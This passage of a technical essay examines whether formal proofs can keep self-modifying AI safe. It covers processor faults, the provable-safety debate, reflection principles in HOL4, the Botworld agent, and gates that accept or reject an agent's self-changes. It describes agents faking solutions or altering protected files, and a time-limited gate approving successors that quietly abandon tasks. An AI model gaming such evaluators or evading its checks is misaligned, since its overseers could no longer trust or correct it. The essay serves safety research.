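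The fuzzing result is good evidence that the compression code handles memory safely, but weaker evidence that the theorems are the reason. Claude itself credited Lean's type system, which also rules out many memory errors in unverified Lean programs. The experiment had no unverified Lean version of zlib for comparison.

### Division on the Pentium

Every theorem about machine code assumes that each instruction does what the processor's manual describes. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, discovered that division on Intel's Pentium processor sometimes gave wrong answers. For example, 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 is 1.33382 to five decimal places, but the Pentium returned 1.33374.

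The chip divided roughly as people do on paper, one digit at a time, but in base 4 and with digits from −2 to 2. At each step it looked up the next digit in a table, using the first few bits of the remainder and the divisor. An approximate lookup is good enough because later digits can correct a digit that is slightly too large or too small. But they can correct it by at most

2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3

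of a unit in the current place. Five entries in the table contained 0 where they should have contained 2. If the remainder was worth 2.6 units, for example, the correct digit left 0.6 for the later digits, which they could supply. The digit 0 left all 2.6, which they could not.

Divisions like Nicely's could have relative errors far larger than rounding error. In the example, the relative error is about 6 × 10⁻⁵, more than 500 billion times the unit roundoff of 64-bit arithmetic. The standard model of floating-point error was therefore false for this chip, and a deviation bound for any program that used division was no longer justified.

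Intel estimated that the fault affected one in nine billion random divisions. By the 3/p rule given earlier, a tester would have needed about 27 billion random trials for a 95% chance of seeing it. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million.

The division method itself was correct, so a proof about the method would have missed the error unless it also covered the table. Chip makers soon began to verify their actual designs. In 1995 J Moore, Tom Lynch and Matt Kaufmann used the theorem prover ACL2 to verify the division program inside AMD's K5 processor. Their proof assumed that the chip's addition and multiplication were correct. David Russinoff later verified floating-point circuits of AMD's Athlon, working from the code that describes them to the design tools. At Intel, John Harrison verified division and square root for the Itanium, which calculated both in software using fused multiply-adds.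 By 2009, according to Roope Kaivola and colleagues, Intel had made formal proof its main way of checking the Core i7's execution units and had dropped most testing of them.

Proof suits division well, because two 64-bit inputs allow 2¹²⁸ combinations and testing can't cover a noticeable share of them. In 2023 engineers reported a proof of a double-precision (64-bit) divider that took 7 hours and 30 minutes of computing after they split the problem into smaller parts. The proof only has to be run once per design. Whole commercial processors are still too complicated to prove correct, so their makers rely on simulation to find errors in how the parts work together.

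Small processors are easier to verify. In 2019 the developers of CakeML and their colleagues proved that compiled CakeML programs run correctly on Silver, a simple research processor, as described in the hardware language Verilog. The trusted computing base of such a program no longer includes the compiler or the processor's design, but it still includes the circuit and the tools that produce it from the Verilog.

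### Faults in individual chips

Two chips made from the same verified design can behave differently, because one may have a manufacturing defect or have worn out. A faulty chip usually crashes. It is more dangerous when the chip returns a wrong result without warning, which is called *silent data corruption*.

In 2021, engineers at Meta reported that they had traced missing database rows to a single processor core, which computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The program used such results as file sizes during decompression, so it treated some files as empty and skipped them. The same core computed 1.1⁵² correctly. No theorem about the program, the compiler or the processor's design would have prevented this.

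Large operators have published estimates of how common these faults are. In 2021, Meta reported that its tests had found hundreds of faulty processors across hundreds of thousands of machines, and Google reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. A 2023 survey of more than a million processors at Alibaba found 3.61 faulty processors per 10,000. During 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed six to silent data corruption. All these figures leave out errors that nobody noticed.

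This brings back the accumulation problem from the case for proof, because the checker has to run at every self-modification and each run has some chance of a hardware error. Suppose a hardware fault makes a single machine accept an invalid proof with probability 10⁻⁵ (an invented figure). If the suggester offered an invalid proof at each of a billion changes, the parent would accept about 10,000 of them. If the parent instead required three machines with independent faults to all accept a proof, the probability of accepting an invalid one would fall to 10⁻¹⁵ per change, or about one in a million over the whole series. Rejecting a valid proof by mistake does little harm, because the agent can check it again or use the default command.

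The machines' faults must be independent. Rerunning the check on the same core may repeat the error, because a faulty core can give the same wrong answer every time, as Meta's did. Three Pentiums with the division flaw would all have returned the same wrong quotient, 1.33374. Using different chips and software helps, but separately written checkers can still share a mistake, as Lean's kernel and Nanoda did.

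Another defence is to check a result by a different method. On a faulty Pentium, multiplying the wrong quotient by 3,145,727 and subtracting the product from 4,195,835 left 256 instead of about 0, because multiplication still worked properly. FloatLib's test that qd + r = n would expose a bad quotient in the same way. Error-correcting memory helps less, because it repairs bits that change in storage but doesn't correct a sum that the processor calculated wrongly.

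The successor also needs protection while it runs. Two processors can do every calculation in parallel and stop if their results differ, but this works only if healthy processors always produce identical results. With language models they usually don't, unless the operator fixes the order of addition, as He and colleagues did. Without a fixed order, the comparison has to allow small differences, so small corruptions could go unnoticed.

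### The dispute over provable safety

Some researchers want to use proof to control advanced AI, whether or not it modifies itself. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call proof humanity's most powerful tool for this purpose, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. They would let an AI write a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, but not the proof checker. Secure hardware would run only programs with valid proofs.

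This applies the suggester-verifier design to much of society, since drones, chip factories and DNA synthesisers would all require proofs before acting. Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of the deployed programs to be ordinary code instead of neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify easily. AI would first learn a skill as a neural network and then help convert it into code.

Tegmark and Omohundro base one of their arguments on the fact that a computer has only finitely many states. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms (every mathematical structure that satisfies them) has a proof from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it.

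The inference is correct if the axioms describe a finite machine completely, because one could then, in principle, list every state the machine can reach and check whether any is unsafe. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so the shortest proof might be too long to write down. If the description is incomplete, the lack of a proof may only mean that an axiom is missing. The argument also doesn't guard against false axioms. If one assumed that Lean's runtime always reserves more than n bytes for an array of n bytes, one could prove that reading a file never overwrites other data, but reading the 156-byte ZIP file would still overwrite other data.

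Tegmark and Omohundro list among their open problems how to bound the error in treating a physical device as a computation, and how to turn that bound into practical limits on the device's behaviour. This would be a deviation bound for physics instead of rounding. They also mention an attack in which someone hides a capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. A proof about the chip's intended logic would not cover this extra component.

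Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had earlier made a more general objection to provably safe AI. He argued that mathematical computers do not exist and that people have to interpret real ones through the laws of physics. Scientists revise those laws from time to time, so he thought a proof might become irrelevant after the next revision. He is right that real computers differ from mathematical ones, as the Pentium showed. Revisions to physics seem a less serious problem, because a new theory would not change how existing chips behave, and confidence that a chip adds correctly comes largely from testing chips.

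Some of Goertzel's readers replied that he had misunderstood the aim. They said Yudkowsky wanted an AI to prove that its changes to itself preserve its values, and was not asking its designers to prove that it is harmless. The objection also applies to this narrower goal, because the AI's proof would still be about a mathematical description of a physical machine.

Andrew Dickson developed the criticism in 2024, using the example of the rover Perseverance, whose engineers used formal tools to check part of the design of its landing computer. Their work could rule out errors in the design, but not a defective transistor, and it proved nothing about whether the rover would land safely. Dickson also asked how the owner of a DNA synthesiser could know that a safety proof applied to that particular machine, since its wiring might have been altered or a back door hidden in it. A full inspection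 might require taking the machine apart, and giving inspectors that much access would create its own security risks.

Omohundro replied that engineers already build reliable bridges from precise rules and models. He said a proof assistant could confirm that a design follows those rules, and anyone could check the result without trusting the designer. He agreed that proof cannot prevent physical failures, but thought it could bound their probability and limit the damage. Another participant objected that the rules for bridges work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still make it collapse. Murray's altered weights are an arithmetic example, since they satisfied every condition the real-number certifier checked.

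The two sides are closer on proofs about code. Dickson expects formal methods to remain useful for finding errors in programs, and some of the advocates now use them this way. According to Lean FRO (2026), Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation has joined the messaging service Signal and Lean's developers in a project to verify Signal's protocol and its implementation in the programming language Rust.

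In a related exchange with Omohundro, one sceptic doubted that anyone would prove useful bounds for neural networks on graphics processors, whose results vary from run to run and whose number formats differ. Omohundro suggested interval arithmetic. A critic answered that for a large language model in 8-bit floating point, the intervals would become too wide to exclude anything. Useful bounds would then require assuming that the rounding errors were not adversarial, but the critic thought that an opponent who controlled the order of addition could influence such a model dangerously.

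Omohundro answered that in dangerous situations an AI should produce a program or a simple network for the task, together with a safety proof, rather than act directly. The critic expected this to make AI systems hopelessly uncompetitive. Results on neural networks give both of them some support. Murray's method failed in 16-bit arithmetic even for small image classifiers, which makes proofs about a large model in 8 bits seem a long way off. But the cruise controllers that Teuber and colleagues verified are much closer to the simple networks Omohundro had in mind.

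## Carrying a guarantee from one generation to the next

A parent that establishes all four premises has a guarantee about one program on one machine. Its successor may rewrite its own code, switch to a smaller number format or move to a new chip. After each change, some premises still hold, but the successor must prove others again.

| Change | The design has the property | The program refines the design | The property survives machine numbers | The machine executes the program |
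|---|---|---|---|---|
| New design | Prove again | Prove again | Prove again | Only for new instructions |
| New code for the same design | Still true | Prove again | Prove again if formulas or operation order change | Only for new instructions |
| New number format | Still true | Still true | Prove again | Only for the new format's instructions |
| New chip | Still true | Still true | Prove again if its arithmetic differs | Prove again |

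New code can need a new proof about its arithmetic even if the design stays the same, as with the two formulas for the softplus derivative. A new chip can also make a new proof necessary if it adds numbers in a different order or replaces subnormal numbers with zero.

### Three policies for the arithmetic

To handle repeated changes of arithmetic, an agent's builders could freeze the arithmetic, write a new proof for each successor, or set a fixed contract with an error allowance. The comparison below has no published source.

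The builders *freeze the arithmetic* when they choose the number formats, the rounding mode and the order of operations once and forbid successors to use any others. The axioms about arithmetic then stay the same in every generation, so all the proofs share one risk that an axiom is false. The parent still needs a proof about each new program, because new weights can amplify rounding errors in the old arithmetic, as Murray's did. But each proof can use the same lemmas.

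Freezing the arithmetic is a minor restriction for integers, since any ordinary processor adds 32-bit integers in the same way. It is a much greater one for neural networks, because it rules out faster kernels that regroup sums. A future chip that adds in another order would also have to emulate the old one in software, which could be far too slow, as TorchLean's bit-level arithmetic is for most uses.

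If the parent instead *proves each successor afresh*, the successor can use any format or chip, and the proof can use the details of that machine. But each new machine brings new axioms. Suppose, for illustration, that each new chip's description has a one in a thousand chance of containing a false axiom. After 10 new chips, the chance that every description is correct is 99%, but after 1,000 it is about 37%. Small risks accumulate again, though more slowly than before, because they grow with the number of new machines rather than the number of self-modifications.

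Under a *contract*, the builders fix a property over the real numbers and an allowance for error. A successor may use any arithmetic whose error is proved to stay within the allowance. In the motor example, the exact force never exceeds 99 newtons and the safe limit is 100, so the contract could allow an error of 0.5 newtons. The 32-bit controller with an error bound of 0.03 newtons passes. The version whose large products mostly cancel fails because its bound is about 3 newtons. Any 16-bit version also fails.

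The parent has to measure each successor's error against the fixed real-number design. If each successor only had to stay within 0.5 newtons of its parent's output, three generations could drift by 1.5 newtons, which is more than the slack. The contract also has to require finite results, and it doesn't help with properties that have no slack, such as exact equalities.

Teuber and colleagues did something close to this for a single controller. They proved it safe for every error up to δ, then used Daisy to choose the number formats. A contract looks like the most practical of the three options for an agent that contains a neural network, at least at 32-bit precision. Freezing suits the counters and the proof checker, which need exact answers and do relatively little arithmetic.

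All three policies rely on a trustworthy check at every handover. If each successor inherits the checker unchanged, the builders have to verify it only once. If a successor may rewrite the checker, the parent has to trust proofs that the new checker accepts, and the Löbian obstacle returns.

### A reflection principle in HOL4

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes an operating system that can replace itself but must never overwrite a certain file. The system could require a proof that each update is safe until the next replacement, and a simple comparison of the code to confirm that the replacement mechanism has not changed. A more flexible system would let updates change the mechanism too. Verifying such a system requires a logical principle that can be applied again at every update.

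A *reflection principle* has the form "if φ is provable, then φ". By Löb's theorem, no consistent system of the relevant kind can prove this for all of its own proofs, so Fallenstein and Kumar added an assumption. They worked in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), which can make statements about functions and sets as well as numbers. In HOL4, they used a complete mathematical description of HOL itself. They call this description inner HOL and the logic they use to reason about it outer HOL.

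The argument has two parts:

1. Kumar and others had already proved that every theorem of inner HOL is true in every model, meaning every interpretation that satisfies the axioms.
2. Fallenstein and Kumar build a particular model in which a statement means the same as it does in outer HOL. A program works through the statement from its smallest parts upwards and produces a proof that the two meanings agree.

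If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in this model, and therefore φ holds in outer HOL.

The model needs a very large collection of sets, and HOL cannot prove that one exists. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume that some type is as large as a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*. This is an uncountable size too large to reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by taking the union of a smaller number of smaller sets. Set theorists commonly study this assumption, but it goes beyond the axioms of HOL.

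The paper's sample statement uses a stand-in for safety, in which version v is safe at step t if v ≠ t + 1. Version 0 is then safe at every step, because adding 1 to a natural number never gives 0. Fallenstein and Kumar chose this example for its simplicity, but the claim about version 0 is false in machine arithmetic. An unsigned 64-bit integer wraps round, so t + 1 is 0 when t = 2⁶⁴ − 1. The reflection principle guarantees only that the statement means the same in inner and outer HOL, and t is a natural number in both.

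### Model polymorphism

This reflection principle works only once. Outer HOL assumes a strongly inaccessible cardinal, but the proofs in inner HOL may use only the ordinary axioms. A successor that reasoned in inner HOL therefore could not justify a successor of its own in the same way. If outer HOL instead assumes n + 1 of these cardinals, each larger than the last, it can accept proofs that assume n of them. An agent that assumed 100 could justify a successor that assumed 99, which could justify one that assumed 98, and so on until none remained.

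*Model polymorphism*, for which the HOL paper cites Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection*, avoids this countdown by leaving the number as a variable. Let LCA(t) be the assumption that there are t nested strongly inaccessible cardinals, with LCA(0) requiring only enough room for HOL's basic infinite type. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The replacement mechanism installs v only if it receives a proof of

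for all t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar proved in HOL4 that, for every v,

if inner HOL proves "for all t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)", then for all t, LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

The conclusion needs one more cardinal than the proof in inner HOL did, but this turns out not to matter. Suppose the initial version, v₀, behaves safely until its first update and has to remain safe for t + 1 updates. The first update installs some v, which then has to be safe for only t more. The theorem guarantees this if LCA(t + 1) is true. Therefore

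LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t + 1, v₀).

The two numbers match again, as they did in the requirement on v. Version v can therefore use the same argument for its own successor, and no generation has a weaker logic than its parent. The name refers to the fact that the proof may use a different model of inner HOL for each value of t.

The builders still have to assume LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that a model satisfying this exists if there is a Mahlo cardinal, an even larger kind of infinity that set theorists also use often. These are assumptions about infinite sets, so nobody can test them on a computer. Trusting successors without limit requires a stronger mathematical assumption, whatever chip the agent runs on.

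Milawa, an older proof assistant, lets a user replace its entire proof checker, according to Fallenstein and Kumar. The user must supply a proof that the old checker could already prove everything the new one can. The new checker can therefore be faster, but it cannot prove anything the old one couldn't.

The program that carries out the HOL4 construction is about 1,800 lines long, with another 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), one reason for the project was that theory alone might give researchers a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties were. The most important difficulty the theory had not revealed came from a feature of HOL that lets one definition, such as the definition of a list, apply to many types.

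### The Botworld agent

The next step was to put these ideas into an agent. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar*, proposed building toy agents that reason about their own modifications, to find out how hard this is and to encourage work on better tools. The Future of Life Institute supported the project with a grant, for which the recommended amount was $36,750.

The agents were to run in Botworld, which MIRI had released as a simple environment for studying self-modification. Botworld's robots are part of a simulated world that changes by fixed rules, and they can build, inspect, destroy and program one another. Standard models instead keep an agent outside its environment and connect the two only through inputs and outputs. The task was to construct a robot that could turn itself into a provably safe agent with the same overall architecture. "Safe" could mean, for example, that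 a particular robot survives. The agent could also raise its minimum required utility over time.

The version of Botworld in HOL is a function that takes the present state of the world and returns the next. To compare choices, Kumar and Fallenstein use a state with a hole where the robot's action would go. The suggester offers an action a and a program π for the robot to run from then on. It must also supply a theorem of the form

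u(h(π, a)) ≥ u(h(default)),

where h gives the result of filling the hole and u is the utility. Since π can be a new program, the theorem covers self-modification as well as ordinary actions.

Kumar and Fallenstein planned to build the agent almost entirely from verified parts. The robots run programs written in CakeML. The theorems come from Candle, a proof assistant for HOL that itself runs on CakeML. Other tools translate definitions from HOL into CakeML and into Candle, and prove each translation correct. By early 2017 the translation tools, the formal Botworld and the agent's design existed, but Candle and the library for model polymorphism were still unfinished.

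Kumar and Fallenstein's slides do not specify the number types in the formal Botworld, or whether u is a natural, integer or real number. The choice of CakeML is reassuring for the robots' programs, because its integers are unbounded and counting with them works as it does with natural numbers in a HOL proof. The simulation also has no physical chip that could depart from the theorem, because the robot's "hardware" is part of a mathematical definition. If someone compiled a robot's program for a real computer, CakeML's guarantee would apply, including its exception for programs that run out of memory.

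One of the two main difficulties Kumar and Fallenstein describe is running the agent's suggester, which is a separate program. Nobody had yet verified a way for a CakeML program to load and run other code, so as a temporary workaround they inserted the suggester's code into the agent's program beforehand.

The other difficulty was scale, because a theorem about the agent's choices has to mention Botworld, the utility function and the machinery of model polymorphism, which all need definitions in Candle's logic. The 2015 reflection library's running time grew faster than the number of definitions. As a partial remedy, Kumar and Fallenstein were working on a library that replaced as many definitions as possible with axioms. This saves time but brings back the danger of false axioms that Selsam and colleagues warned about.

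In 2017 Kumar thought a self-improving Botworld agent looked possible but would take more effort than he had expected. He estimated four more person-years, on top of more than 25 already spent on the underlying tools. Two years later, in an interview for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), Kumar called the attempt to prove a theorem about several steps of self-reflection a massive undertaking. He said the team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and had a better idea of what a prototype would take, but he did not report a finished agent.

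### What became of Candle

Candle has since become a working proof assistant. Its developers proved in HOL4 that it accepts only true theorems, and they compiled it to machine code with CakeML's verified compiler. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, anyone can download it, along with an adapted copy of HOL Light, the established proof assistant on which it is based.

The problem of running new code also has a solution. In *Cakes That Bake Cakes* (2023), Sewell, Myreen and colleagues, including Kumar, describe a version of CakeML in which a running program can compile and run new code, with a proof that covers the whole process. To their knowledge, it was the first verified runtime that could support a proof assistant of the usual design. A Botworld agent built today could load its suggester this way, but the work of reflecting many definitions would remain.

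At least one developer, emberian, has tried to use Candle for self-modification, in a self-published project called *svenvs*. The system accepts changes from an untrusted AI only with a proof that they are safe. The developer claims to have proved that the system could replace the core of its own proof checker while running, provided the new core is a sound extension of the old one. Nobody has run that replacement, although a test program did add a proven-safe rule to its own tools. Nobody has independently reviewed the project, so these claims are weaker evidence than the published work on CakeML.

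The project's main gap is a missing proof that the checker can safely adopt a stronger logic. The developer attributes this gap to the time and memory needed to process the large-cardinal assumptions in the reflection library. If that is right, the obstacle is still the scaling problem that Kumar and Fallenstein described in 2017.

### Agents with a fixed checker

Most recent self-modifying agents avoid the problem of self-trust because they cannot modify their checker. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that solves mathematics problems by writing proofs in Lean. The agent can rewrite its prompts, its tools and the procedure it uses to make further changes, but not the trusted runtime, which runs Lean, manages the problems and calculates the scores.

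The runtime ignores the agent's claims of success and checks every proof again with a fixed copy of Lean. It rejects proofs with missing steps and any attempt to replace the problem with a different theorem. The agent's code runs in separate processes, and if it alters protected files, the runtime reverses or rejects the change.

The first version of the agent made one attempt at each problem. After 15 generations, the best version solved 45.1% of 244 test problems that were not used for selection, up from 12.7% at the start. In a second run with a fixed set of training problems, the best version that Li and colleagues tested reached 32.0%.

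In the main run, the training problems became harder as the agents improved, so raw scores from different generations were not comparable. Li and colleagues therefore tested the best agent on both the old and the new problems and rescaled the scores. If it solved 40% of the old set and 32% of the new one, for example, they would multiply scores on the new set by a further 1.25. Like the recorded score in the earlier rule against evaluator drift, this rescaling keeps the best agent's score the same when the evaluator changes. But each ratio contains some chance error, and these errors multiply over the generations. The separate test set provided a fixed standard for comparison.

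The proofs in this system are about mathematics problems, not the successors. The system favours versions that solve more problems, without any proof that a new version is safe or better than its parent. The fixed checker stops an agent from faking a solution, but it would not detect a harmful change that didn't affect the score. Any bugs in the checker also remain until someone outside the loop installs a repair, such as the July 2026 fix to Lean's kernel.

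Li and colleagues developed their method from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that rewrites its own code and tests each new version on programming problems. Its name recalls Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it uses test results instead of proofs. It keeps an archive of versions, not just the latest. Li and colleagues choose parents from their own archive in a similar way to the Darwin Gödel Machine, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring so far.

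An advantage of testing is that it runs the actual program on the actual chip, with all its rounding and overflow, so nobody has to describe the machine's arithmetic correctly beforehand. If the program passes, it behaved correctly on that input, whether or not any of the four premises is true in general. A proof can cover every input, but only if its description of the machine is right.

### No automatic gate is always right

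Whether it uses proofs or tests, a self-modifying agent needs a *gate*, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no automatic gate can give the right answer for every proposal. Their gate V takes the present program p and a candidate q, always stops, and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. The theorem uses a very simple score:

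J(p) = 1 if p stops on input 0 and outputs 1, and J(p) = 0 otherwise.

A candidate is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). A gate is *sound* if it accepts only improvements, and *complete* if it accepts all of them. Suppose some gate V is both, and let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. Now let q be a program that, on input 0, runs V on p and q's own code:

- If V(p, q) = 1, q outputs 0.
- If V(p, q) = 0, q outputs 1.

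If V accepts q, then J(q) = 0, so V has accepted a candidate that is no better than p. If V rejects q, then J(q) = 1, so V has rejected a real improvement. Either way V makes a mistake, which contradicts the assumption. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no program can decide any nontrivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. They extend it to a search procedure that has to find only one improvement in a list of proposals. Even if the procedure can read the code that generates the list, a self-referring candidate can make it fail.

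Randomness does not help either. If a gate flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time, a computer could try every possible sequence of flips and take the majority answer. That would be a perfect gate, which cannot exist. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists.

Safe self-modification is still possible under the theorem, because an incomplete gate can be sound. A gate that rejects every change is sound but useless. The Gödel machine's gate, which requires a proof of improvement, is more useful, but Moser and colleagues show that such a gate misses infinitely many improvements. A computer could list every pair of programs p and q for which a proof exists that q is better than p, but no computer can list every pair for which q is in fact better. In some of those pairs, q is better because p runs forever, and a system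 that proves only truths cannot prove every true statement that a program runs forever.

The programs in the theorem run on an idealised machine with unlimited memory, so a proof that q is an improvement when run on that machine may not hold when q runs on a 64-bit chip.

### What bounded evaluation misses

A perfect gate is possible for a smaller task. Moser and colleagues replace J with J_T, which is 1 only if the program outputs 1 within T steps, and limit the number of candidates the gate considers. The gate can then run each program for T steps and compare the results, which makes it sound and complete for J_T.

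The self-referring candidate is no longer a problem, because the gate takes more than T steps to run. A candidate that tries to run the gate cannot finish in time, so it scores 0 and the gate correctly rejects it.

But the builders want a high J, and the gate measures J_T. The gate misses an arithmetic fault such as the stalled shutdown counter if the check ends before the fault appears.

Number types matter again when the score comes from interaction with an environment. To compute such a score exactly, Moser and colleagues assume, among other things, that all probabilities and rewards are rational numbers, which a computer can compare exactly. With arbitrary real numbers, it may be impossible to decide whether one score is higher than another, because two equal scores agree in every digit the computer has time to calculate. Floating-point scores are easy to compare, but they are rounded,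 so the gate may get their order wrong.

A bounded gate can approve a series of programs in which each generation solves fewer tasks than the last. Moser and colleagues prove this by constructing such a series, illustrated here with ten tasks. The first program solves all ten, but always just after the time limit. Each successor solves one more task within the limit and gives up on another.

| Generation | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved eventually |
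|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate uses only the middle column, so it accepts every change, although the final program solves half as many tasks as the first. None of these programs refers to the gate or tries to deceive it. The rule that kept a recorded score and limited the loss to 2e does not help here, because it assumes every computed score is within a small distance e of the true score. The first program's measured score is 0, but its true score is 10.

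Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the time limit for routine checks and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the tasks that later versions had abandoned. They do not determine how fast the true score could fall if the agent adapted its proposals to the timing of those longer checks.
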